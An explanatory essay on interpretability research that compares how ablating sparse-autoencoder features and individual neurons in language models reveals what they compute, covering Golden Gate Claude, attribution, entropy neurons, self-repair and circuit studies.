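In May 2024, a few days after publishing the paper, Anthropic let the public talk for 24 hours to a version of Claude with the bridge feature turned up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* lists some typical replies. When a user asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When a user asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) reports in his own *Golden Gate Claude* that when he asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

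Anthropic changed the model's activations directly, and stressed that it had not used hidden instructions or further training to tell the model to pretend to be a bridge. It called the change "precise" and "surgical". Those words describe the edit, which affects one direction in one layer, better than they describe the results. A model that brings up a bridge when asked for pet names has become worse at answering the question, and Anthropic later measured side effects of this kind.

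The demonstration showed that the effect was not confined to a few chosen prompts, but it involved only one feature, so it could not show whether other features would work as well.

### Ablating features on a question about Kobe Bryant

Pinning a feature far above its natural range doesn't show what the feature does in ordinary use. To study this, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet an unfinished sentence: "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers, so the answer is Sacramento. To get there, the model has to link Bryant to Los Angeles, Los Angeles to California, and California to its capital, but the sentence mentions neither Los Angeles nor California.

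The researchers measured how far the logit of "Sacramento" exceeded that of "Albany", the model's next most likely capital. They set each active feature to zero at one token position at a time and recorded how the gap changed. The ablations in the one-layer model instead removed a feature from the whole passage. Testing one position at a time requires a separate run for every active feature at every position. With up to about 300 active features on a typical token, even this short sentence could require several thousand runs.

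A cheaper method, called attribution, estimates all these effects together. Let g be the gradient of the logit gap with respect to the residual stream at one token, meaning a vector that gives the gap's sensitivity to a small change in each coordinate. The attribution of feature i at that token is

attribution = f_i × (d_i · g)

The product d_i · g is the change in the gap per unit of the feature, and f_i is the number of units present. If the rest of the model were linear, removing the feature would reduce the gap by exactly f_i (d_i · g). One forward and one backward pass through the model give g for every token, so the researchers can compute every feature's attribution without running the model again. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) also uses linear approximations to find the features that matter most to a behaviour and the connections between them.

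Attribution can overestimate or underestimate the effect of an ablation, because the gradient describes only small changes and an ablation may be large. Suppose a feature has an activation of 5, and a later layer responds only to the part above 3. The response is 2, and ablation removes all of it. But near 5, each unit of the feature changes the response by 1, so attribution predicts a loss of 5. Now suppose the response rises with the feature up to an activation of 2 and then levels off. Ablation again removes 2, but a small change near 5 makes no difference, so attribution predicts no loss.

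On the Sacramento question, attribution worked well. Eight of the ten features with the highest attributions were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects. Ranking the features by how active they were found only three of those ten. The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. Three of these five were far down the list by activation:

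| Feature | Rank by activation across the prompt |
|---|---|
| Los Angeles Lakers | 70th |
| California | 97th |
| Los Angeles | 162nd |

A researcher who read only the most active features would have missed most of the steps between the player and the capital.

The team found something similar with a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". They measured features' effects on the gap between "sad" and "happy" as the next word. The two features with the largest effects, by attribution or ablation, represented a desire to be alone and sadness. The most active features, apart from several that responded to the start of the text, included one for "be" in phrases like "want to be" and another for the word "alone".

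Over these two prompts, attribution had a correlation of about 0.81 with ablation effects, compared with 0.12 for activation. Activation predicts ablation effects poorly because it measures only how much of a feature is present, while attribution also takes into account how much the answer depends on it. Templeton and colleagues suggest that attribution would be more accurate if it were refined to allow for attention layers whose response has levelled off.

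To test whether these features mattered to the answer or were merely related to the topic, the researchers gave the model a second prompt about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, which it should complete with "Boston". The Kobe Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest ablation effects, followed by features for rivalry and competition. The California and Los Angeles features now had little effect, as would be expected if they contributed the location in the first prompt, since the second does not depend on it.

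The researchers call the Sacramento example "somewhat cherry-picked". When they compared "Sacramento" with a different token, the leading features could instead relate broadly to trivia questions or places. On some other prompts, the influential features mainly reflected the words of the prompt or the coming output and revealed no intermediate steps. The researchers suspect that in those cases the important computation happens before or after the middle layer they studied.

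In *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers also report evidence that SAEs can find causally meaningful intermediate variables in the language model GPT-2 XL. Before this work, they had thought it much more likely that SAEs were only finding clusters in the data or directions that directly affect the logits.

### The missing comparison with neurons

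Anthropic's researchers did not pin or ablate individual neurons as matched controls in either paper or its appendices. They compared features with neurons using activations, logit weights and interpretability scores, and their only neuron ablation zeroed the one-layer model's whole MLP layer. The experiments therefore show that some features have effects that fit their labels, but not that neurons would have done worse in the same tests.

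For the Arabic-script feature, the logit weights give some idea of what a control experiment on a neuron would have shown. The best-matching neuron is one for mixed non-English languages. Many of the tokens it promotes most appear to be Russian or Korean, and its weights on Arabic tokens are only slightly positive on average, with some negative. Pinning it would therefore probably have produced a mixture of scripts with little Arabic. This prediction covers only one neuron in a very small model, and no such simple calculation is available for Claude 3 Sonnet.

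Templeton and colleagues also did not report pushing the model equally hard along random directions, or how many features they pinned without getting a recognizable effect. They did compare features with one other way of steering, for seven concepts. For each concept, they averaged the model's activations on one or two texts that contained it and subtracted the average on one or two texts that did not. They then added multiples of this difference to the residual stream and adjusted the strength by hand. Steering with the difference worked about as well as steering with the feature for two concepts, but only the feature changed the output usefully for the other five.

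This comparison favours features in two ways. The researchers chose the seven cases because pinning the feature had already worked, so the other method could at best match it. They also built each difference from only a few texts, which leaves a lot of irrelevant detail in it. They acknowledge that with more examples, methods that don't use features might work as well or better. They think the main advantage of SAEs for steering is probably that SAEs can reveal concepts nobody had thought to look for.

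## What does ablating a single neuron reveal, and what does it miss?

Researchers were ablating single neurons in networks years before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model. Ablating a neuron overwrites only one number, but the results have proved hard to interpret. A neuron can matter even if removing it has little effect, and a large effect may not reveal what the neuron does. The size of the effect also depends on the replacement value the researcher chooses.

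### What to put in the neuron's place

Many researchers ablate a neuron by setting its activation to zero. Others replace the activation with its mean over a body of text, or with its value on another randomly chosen text, which is called resampling. None of these replacements depends on the current text, so each removes whatever information the neuron carried about that text.

They can also do a second kind of harm. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, in which the model loses information, from spoofing, in which the replacement misleads later layers. Spoofing can make them treat the text as a different one, or give them a combination of activations that never arose in training. Only deletion measures how much the model relies on the component. Li and Janson therefore search for the constant that does the least damage:

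a* = the value of a that minimizes L(a)

L(a) is the average loss when the component is fixed at a, measured against the original model's predictions. No replacement that ignores the text can have a lower average loss than the best fixed value, because the loss under a random replacement is an average of L(a) over the values it takes, and an average can't be lower than the minimum.

They tested this optimal ablation on attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) and whole MLP layers of GPT-2 Small, using prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zeroing, 17.7 per cent as much as resampling and 33.0 per cent as much as substituting the mean. Most of the damage from the usual methods was therefore spoofing, though the proportions may differ for single neurons.

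Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, propose setting an ablated neuron to its most common value, or peak. They suspect that a neuron stays at a default value unless it detects something, so using the default should disturb later layers least. They tested coordinates inside attention layers, not MLP neurons, and ablated many at once. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions after they ablated a random half of these coordinates in two language models (OPT and Mistral), a model that fills in masked words (RoBERTa) and an image classifier (ViT).

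| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Peak | 44.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Resampled from random tokens or pixels | 27.5 | 26.1 | 24.8 | 39.3 |

Peak, mean and zero ablation gave similar results, and some of the differences between them are no larger than the variation between random selections of neurons. When the researchers removed 90 per cent of the coordinates in RoBERTa, the order reversed, with zero at 11.2 per cent and peak at 6.4 per cent. Resampling did worst, but its replacement values came from meaningless input, which is a harsher test than taking them from ordinary text.

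Other comparisons favour zero ablation over mean ablation. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found mean ablation significantly more damaging in image networks. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports that mean ablation gave more variable results in models that score a chatbot's answers. One possible reason is that a neuron may never take its mean value. For example, a ReLU neuron that outputs 0 on nine inputs out of ten and 10 on the other has a mean of 1, which it never outputs. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) makes a similar point about whole activation vectors, where the average of "high confidence" and "low confidence" need not represent "medium confidence".

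Zero isn't always neutral either. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. The midpoint, 4, favours neither. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement takes it past the midpoint and past 2, so later layers receive an exaggerated signal for "false". Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure this with a number they call the dose:

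λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint, v is the replacement, and Δ is the neuron's activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the current one. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the distinction, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. In the example, zeroing gives a dose of −2 on the true statement and +2 on the false one. It doubles the signal on both statements and also reverses it on the true one, though the researcher meant to remove it.

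### Selectivity and damage in image networks

An early dispute concerned whether neurons that respond to only one kind of input matter more than others. Morcos and colleagues measured a unit's selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. The score is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. They then set each unit to zero and recorded the rise in loss. In convolutional networks, which apply the same filter across an image, they treated a filter's whole output as one unit.

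A unit's selectivity hardly predicted how much ablating it damaged the network's performance. The rank correlation was 0.095 in a small network trained on handwritten digits and −0.428 in a convolutional network trained on small photographs, where the negative correlation came mostly from the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, highly selective units were no more important than less selective ones. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance, and that studying them to understand a network might be misleading.

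Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found that removing a single unit can greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes while barely changing overall accuracy. One network they tested was AlexNet, an image network trained to recognize 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points on one class in 365 lowers overall accuracy by just 0.06 points.

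More than half the units in the last convolutional layer each lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates such effects, because accuracy on some class will drop by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the test with randomly rotated directions in place of the units, and the largest drop in any class was smaller. Removing more selective units also tended to cause larger drops in the worst-affected class. Both papers' measurements can be right, since removing a selective unit may greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes but barely change the average.

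The same dilution is more severe in language models. If removing a neuron adds 2 to the loss on one token in 100,000, the average loss rises by only 0.00002. Researchers therefore have to look at the texts where a neuron might matter.

### Knowledge neurons

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) presents an attribution method for finding the neurons that matter most when a model fills in the blank in a factual sentence. Suppressing those neurons weakened the model's expression of the fact, and amplifying them strengthened it. In two preliminary case studies, the researchers also used the neurons to try to update or erase facts. They acknowledged that they had tested only fill-in-the-blank sentences and had barely explored how the neurons interact.

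These results don't establish that the neurons store the fact. Suppressing a neuron can show that the model needs it to complete a particular sentence, but the neuron might have a more general job, such as making the names of capital cities more likely. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) tested a related assumption and found that the layer where a standard tracing method located a fact gave almost no guidance about which layer to edit to change it. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) argues more directly that the idea of neurons storing facts is at best an oversimplification, partly because the same editing methods can change a model's grammar, which few people would call a stored fact.

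### Neurons that regulate confidence

The best-understood neurons in language models affect how confident a prediction is but have little effect on which token the model predicts. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied these "entropy neurons" in the last layer of several models with up to 7 billion parameters. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so a confident prediction has low entropy.

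An entropy neuron has large output weights but adds almost nothing directly to any logit. In GPT-2 Small, the final matrix maps about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions to almost zero, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely to those dimensions. Their output still increases the norm of the residual stream vector, so layer normalization divides the whole vector by a larger number. If this halves logits of 4, 2 and 0, the top token's probability falls from 87 to 67 per cent and the ranking stays the same.

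To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed single neurons at their mean activations on 25,600 tokens of web text. They measured the change in loss with normalization working as usual, then again with its scale frozen. The two results hardly differed for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For the six entropy neurons they examined, freezing the scale removed much of the effect on loss, and in some cases most of it.

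Neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small has an especially strong effect. The researchers gave the model passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once, so that it could predict the second copy confidently. During the second copy, they capped the neuron at its average value from the first copy. Entropy fell by up to 70 per cent, which suggests that the neuron normally restrains the model's confidence on repeated text. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. These effects partly cancel in the average loss, so a researcher who looked only at that average could miss much of what the neuron does.

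If entropy neurons work through layer normalization, they should have no such effect in a model without it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that versions of GPT-2 with layer normalization removed are overconfident. When researchers ablated the three strongest confidence neurons in a comparison model that kept normalization, its entropy matched that of the model without normalization, at about 2.785. The two models' losses still differed by about 2 per cent, so losing these neurons doesn't fully explain the overconfidence.

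Later studies mostly ablate entropy neurons as a group. *INTRYGUE* (2026) reports that fixing the 30 strongest at their mean activations consistently lowered entropy in three models during question answering, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer changed almost nothing. Entropy neurons don't seem to explain why training a model as a chatbot changes its confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) selected ten from the last layer before and after such training and found largely the same neurons, with very similar weight measurements.

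### A neuron that carries half of a verdict

Ahmad and colleagues found an unusually influential neuron earlier in a model. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, using pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. In Llama 3 8B, they took one neuron in layer 18 and gave it the value it had on the partner statement. The logit gap in favour of the right answer, summed over both statements in a pair, fell from 7.78 to 3.67 on average, so this neuron accounted for 52.7 per cent of the gap. In Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, two neurons together accounted for 53.9 to 56.6 per cent.

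This is a very large effect for one neuron among hundreds of thousands. It comes from reversing the neuron's signal, and removing the signal would presumably do less. Even after the swap, the remaining gap favoured the right answer on average. The researchers tested only statements that the model had judged correctly and measured only a one-word verdict, so the result may not apply to longer answers.

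### Why a small effect can mislead

Later layers can make up for an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They first calculated each layer's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer without passing through later layers. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most layers, this lowered that logit by less than the direct effect, even though the replacement also removed anything that later layers had built on the original output.

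Ablating an attention layer sometimes made a later attention layer contribute more than before. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the top answer also lowered it less. In the middle of the model, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network, so it can't have learned to compensate by training with missing parts.

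Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect, which they call self-repair, on ordinary text by removing single attention heads. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model predicted the correct token more strongly without the head.

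They identified two causes. First, removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream, so layer normalization divides by a smaller number and amplifies what is left. By their rough estimate, this offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. Second, a small number of neurons partly cancel what earlier components added. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. For one head in Llama 7B, the neuron that compensated most offset at least 10 per cent of the head's direct effect on over 40 per cent of the tokens examined.

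The word "repair" suggests that the model reacts to damage. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it doesn't. They varied the dose applied to their influential neurons and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the verdict. Over the natural range of activations, the contribution was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the influential neuron, and the slope γ is the strength of the connection between that neuron and the later unit. If γ is negative, the later unit counteracts the neuron in the intact model too, and does so less as the neuron's signal weakens. Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The researchers had picked units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere.

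On this account, an ablation correctly measures what the model loses overall without the neuron, but it understates the neuron's own contribution. The evidence from McGrath and colleagues and from Rushing and Nanda concerns layers and attention heads, so it is still unclear how often a model compensates in this way for the loss of a single MLP neuron.

Ablating a neuron can also have little effect because many others contribute to the same output. Suppose that 50 neurons each add 0.1 to the correct token's logit, and that without them the token would be tied with the only other candidate. Removing one neuron lowers the token's probability from 99.33 to 99.26 per cent. Removing all 50 lowers it to 50 per cent, but testing them one at a time would make each look unimportant.

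Zhou and colleagues saw a milder version of this in AlexNet. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by over 40, while removing random units made a negligible difference. When they trained a version with dropout on the last convolutional layer, which encourages a network to spread information across units, the worst damage from removing any one unit in that layer was much smaller.

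### Why a large effect can mislead

A neuron may have several functions, and ablating it disrupts all of them. Entropy neurons, for example, seem to have a clear role in the model's confidence, but ablating them can also change which information the model uses. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) tested them on questions where a passage in the prompt contradicted what the model had learned in training. Ablating the entropy neurons made the model more likely to follow the passage. In Phi-1.5, a small language model, this changed the source of the answers more than ablating nearly any of 100 random sets with the same number of neurons. The paper's score for the shift towards the passage was modest, from 2 per cent in Pythia 1.4B to 6.2 per cent in Llama 3 8B.

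A researcher who had seen only this experiment might have said these neurons make the model ignore the prompt. That may be compatible with their holding back the model's confidence, since lower confidence in repeated text could also discourage copying. We can't tell from the ablation alone whether the neurons have one function or two.

The ablations that do the most damage can be the least informative. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) argues that disabling a handful of critical neurons can cripple a language model. As a control, the researchers disabled up to 1,000 random units in another part of the MLP layers, which caused only moderate harm. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) describes a similar collapse in models that caption images, where disabling a small set of neurons in the language part ruined the captions' fluency and their match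 to the images. To impair captions of dogs, the researchers disabled 20,000 neurons in the part that processes images, about 8 per cent of the total there, and the model's basic abilities survived.

A general collapse shows that the model can't run normally without those neurons, but little about what they compute. They might represent something the model needs for every text, or they might keep later activations at a workable scale. Spoofing could also cause the collapse, which researchers could check by trying several replacement values.

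### Which of these problems do features share?

The choice of reference value usually matters less for a feature than for a neuron. Most features are off on nearly every token, so zero is their most common value and close to their mean. The choice still matters when a feature is active on a large share of tokens or when the replacement value is resampled. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses two kinds of resampling. One draws a new value at every token, which can turn a feature on where it was off. The other changes the feature only where it is active and draws only nonzero values.

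Ablating a monosemantic feature also avoids much of the confusion that arises when a neuron has several functions, though the feature's weak activations may not fit its label. But an SAE may split one concept among several features, and ablating any one of them may then have as little effect as ablating one of 50 neurons that share a function.

Self-repair should affect features as much as neurons, because later layers receive only a changed vector, which doesn't show which unit the researcher edited. McGrath and colleagues left open whether the Hydra effect occurs for features. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between their outputs. When the researchers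 changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

If the next layer was going to cancel part of a feature anyway, ablating the feature will change the output less than its activation suggests. Patrawala and colleagues think this cancellation may also help explain why researchers have to pin features so strongly to steer a model. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show this pattern, so researchers could test the idea by checking whether weaker pins are enough in those models.

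## Which are the better units when features and neurons are ablated side by side?

Anthropic's two papers did not run the same ablations on neurons as on features. Other researchers have since compared the two, and their results conflict. In one study, ablating features damaged a model's recall of facts far more than ablating neurons did. In another, fewer than a hundred features explained a grammatical skill better than a thousand of what the study called neurons. This advantage almost vanished when a later team repeated the test with neurons from inside the MLP layer. Features have also done no better than the raw coordinates of the residual stream at isolating a single variable. Much of the disagreement comes from what each team called a neuron and how it chose the units to test.

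### Recall of facts in Gemma 2

The most striking result for features comes from *The Knowledge Microscope*. Its researchers gave two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, unfinished sentences from ParaRel, a collection of facts in several phrasings. One example is "The official language of Republic of Ingushetia is", which the model should complete with "Russian". They ablated units and measured the relative fall in the probability of the right answer:

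drop = (p_before − p_after) / p_before

The researchers took features from three sites in each layer: the MLP activations, the residual stream after attention, and the residual stream after the MLP. The post-MLP features had the largest effect. Ablating the single most active one lowered the answer's probability by about 60 per cent, roughly three times the effect of ablating one neuron. Ablating every feature whose activation exceeded 30 per cent of the highest lowered the probability by about 85 per cent, 1.9 times as much as ablating a set of neurons chosen by a threshold.

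Features also scored about four times as high as neurons on interpretability. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the three facts that activated a unit most and predict its activation on six others. When they scored units one at a time, the correlation between predicted and true activations reached about 0.7 for the most active features and stayed below 0.4 for the most active neurons. Six examples give a very noisy score for any one unit, but the noise should largely average out over many units.

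The last test was erasing information. The researchers invented 1,500 private facts, such as phone numbers and home addresses, wrote six phrasings of each, and trained the models on them. To erase a fact using neurons, they set each chosen neuron's column of W_out to zero, which permanently ablates the neuron. Their feature method, FeatureEdit, finds the positions where a chosen feature's direction has a coefficient above 0.1 in magnitude and zeroes only the weights it matches to those positions. The table gives approximate results. Perplexity measures prediction error on ordinary text, so a smaller change is better.

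| Result after erasure | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to give the private fact | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Fails when the question is rephrased | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Still answers unrelated questions | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Relative change in perplexity | 0.1 | 0.3 |

FeatureEdit did better on all four measures. However, after the neuron method was applied, the model could answer only a fifth of unrelated questions. The method had evidently removed far too much, and a more cautious choice of neurons might have done less harm. The test also depends on FeatureEdit's rule for translating a feature into weights, which the researchers call "suboptimal".

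### What else differed in the test on facts

Post-MLP features can reflect anything the model has computed up to that layer, while each neuron belongs to a single MLP. Features taken from MLP activations are a closer match for neurons, and ablating them lowered the answer's probability by about three-quarters, compared with about 45 per cent for neurons. The difference in where the units were taken from therefore seems to explain only a small part of the gap between features and neurons.

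The researchers also selected features by how active they were, but neurons with integrated gradients, an attribution method that estimates how much the answer depends on each neuron. This should have helped the neurons, since attribution predicted ablation effects in Claude 3 Sonnet far better than activation did. But the most active features are those whose removal moves the activation vector furthest. The researchers did not match the sizes of the edits or the number of units in the two thresholded sets.

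The most serious problem is reconstruction error. According to the paper's appendix on ablation, the researchers replaced the original vector with the edited reconstruction, then compared the answer's probability with its probability in the untouched model. The measured drop therefore includes any damage from the reconstruction itself. The neuron results don't include this damage, because the researchers zeroed neurons in place.

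Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.50 in the untouched model, 0.30 when the unedited reconstruction replaces the vector, and 0.20 when one feature is also removed. The measured drop would be 60 per cent, but removing the feature causes only the fall from 0.30 to 0.20, which is 33 per cent. The description of the procedure includes no run with an unedited reconstruction, so we don't know how much of the reported drop comes from the reconstruction and how much from removing the feature.

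Reconstruction error could explain much of the drop attributed to removing the first feature, but it can't explain why the drop grew from about 60 to 85 per cent as the researchers removed more. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, measured the effect of reconstruction error for four SAEs in a smaller model. In an early layer, one SAE's reconstructions preserved 95 per cent of the model's knowledge of which country and continent cities are in, and another's preserved almost none. The SAEs for Gemma may be much better than the worst of these, but *The Knowledge Microscope* is unclear about which SAEs it used. Its main text names Google's ready-made Gemma Scope set, while an appendix lists settings for training SAEs of a different design.

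*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports much smaller effects for SAE features in GPT-2. The features each respond to a particular name, in sentences where the model has to say who received an object. Ablating the most selective feature lowered the average logit gap between the right and wrong names only from 3.71 to 3.60, and the model still chose correctly on 98 per cent of prompts with fifteen features ablated. Averaging over all prompts makes each feature's effect look smaller, since a feature matters mainly when its own name is the answer. Even so, a 60 per cent drop from ablating one feature is probably not typical.

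### Choosing both kinds of unit by the same rule

In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used the same criterion to select neurons and features that respond to storytelling. A language model rated thousands of short passages for how story-like they were, and the researchers selected every neuron and every residual-stream feature whose average activation had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with the ratings. They then ablated all the selected neurons, or all the selected features, and measured the rise in loss on 394 other passages that people had rated.

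If the ablated units are specific to stories, the loss should rise more on story-like passages. The table gives the correlation between the rise in loss and the human ratings.

| Model | Neurons ablated | Correlation | Features ablated | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2,534 | 0.84 | 695 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3,470 | 0.65 | 2,529 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,157 | 0.65 | 1,211 | 0.84 |

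Random sets of the same sizes gave correlations close to zero. Features and neurons did equally well in GPT-2. In the two larger models, ablating features caused damage more specific to stories than ablating neurons did, although there were fewer features than neurons.

This is better evidence for features than the test on facts, but it concerns only where the damage falls, and the correlation can be high even if the total damage is small. It is also unclear how many of the selected units represent storytelling itself. One of the Gemma features most strongly correlated with the ratings is labeled "punctuation and sentence endings", so some of the damage may reflect how stories are punctuated.

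### How many units does a behaviour need?

Another way to compare units is to count how many it takes to account for a behaviour. A circuit is a set of units, usually with their connections, that is meant to account for a behaviour. Two studies looked for circuits for subject–verb agreement. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do", although the nearest noun, "managers", is plural.

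Let m be the logit of the correct verb minus that of the incorrect one, averaged over many sentences. Researchers measure it in the intact model, M, and again with every unit fixed at its average activation, which they write as ∅. They then fix only the units outside the circuit C, so that the circuit has to do the work alone:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Finally, they fix the units in the circuit and leave all the others running:

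completeness = (m(M without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, since a lower completeness score means a more complete circuit. Suppose m is 4 in the intact model and 0 when every unit is fixed. A circuit that reaches 3 by itself has a faithfulness of 0.75. If the rest of the model still reaches 2 without the circuit, the completeness is 0.5, so the other units can produce half of the intact model's m. Measuring completeness would expose units that take over by self-repair, which ablating one unit can miss.

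*Sparse Feature Circuits* found that features were clearly better units than neurons in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Fewer than 100 nodes in a feature circuit explained most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. Ablating a few features destroyed the model's preference for the right verb, whereas hundreds of neurons had to be ablated for the same effect. Human raters also found the features significantly easier to interpret.

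The count makes features look somewhat better than they are, because the circuits could include reconstruction errors as nodes. Each error is a whole vector, whereas a neuron is a single number, and the researchers acknowledge that the two are not comparable. When they left out the errors in the residual stream, the circuits explained much less of the behaviour. Leaving out the errors from MLP and attention layers had a smaller effect.

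In a more practical test from the same study, a person had to choose what to remove. The researchers trained a classifier on Pythia's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. The researchers examined the 67 features in the classifier's circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in each profession, so that its predictions would match gender about 50 per cent of the time if it ignored gender.

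| Classifier | Matches profession (%) | Matches gender (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 |
| 55 features ablated, chosen by reading them | 88.5 | 54.0 |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with the test labels | 75.5 | 73.2 |

The researchers could interpret essentially none of the neurons, so they used labels from the balanced data to find the 55 that contributed most to detecting gender. Ablating features worked better, even though the feature method did not use those labels.

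### Why neurons caught up

A footnote in *Sparse Feature Circuits* defines a "neuron" as any coordinate of the model's activations, whether or not a nonlinear function precedes it. Its MLP neurons are coordinates of the layer's output, W_out a, rather than of the hidden activations a. The difference matters because W_out spreads each hidden neuron's activation over many output coordinates. If a hidden neuron's column in W_out is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), its contribution is spread over four output coordinates, each of which also carries contributions from every other active hidden neuron.

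*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* repeats the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B with neurons in the stricter sense. The researchers found each circuit using 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 others. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE features.

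The remaining gap came from the method of choosing units. Both teams had used integrated gradients, which compares a unit's activation v on one sentence with its activation v′ on a partner sentence whose subject has the other grammatical number:

IG(v) = (v − v′) × average of ∂m/∂v as the activation moves from v′ to v

Integrated gradients averages the gradient as the activation rises from zero, which corrects the errors that attribution makes because it uses the gradient at a single point. In the earlier example of a unit with an activation of 5 that has an effect only above 3, attribution predicts a loss of 5 instead of 2. The gradient is 0 for the first three-fifths of the rise and 1 for the rest, so its average is 0.4. Multiplying this by the activation of 5 gives the correct loss of 2. However, the average has to be estimated from several gradients, ten in this study, and the results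 can be noisy in deep models.

The researchers replaced it with relevance patching, or RelP, which needs only one gradient. RelP computes that gradient in a simplified copy of the model, m_s:

RelP(v) = (v − v′) × ∂m_s/∂v

The copy holds several nonlinear quantities constant at their values on the current text: the attention weights, the number by which normalization divides the residual stream, and one factor in each MLP neuron. In Llama, each neuron's activation is the product s × g × u, where g and u are linear functions of the residual stream and s is the factor that RelP holds constant.

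A gradient method double-counts when two readings are multiplied. If s = 1, g = 2 and u = 3, the neuron's activation is 6, but the method credits 6 to g and another 6 to u. RelP therefore halves the gradient wherever two such readings are multiplied. The final test of each circuit still runs on the real model, so a poor approximation could lead the researchers to choose the wrong neurons but could not inflate the circuit's score.

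With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 460,000 neurons, and the study counts a neuron separately at each token position where it appears. RelP helped features from MLP outputs only slightly and features from the residual stream not at all, so neurons now performed about as well as features. Nothing suggests that the method was built to favour neurons. *RelP* (2025) reports that the method predicts the effects of real interventions better than ordinary attribution does in several model families, particularly for the residual stream and MLP outputs.

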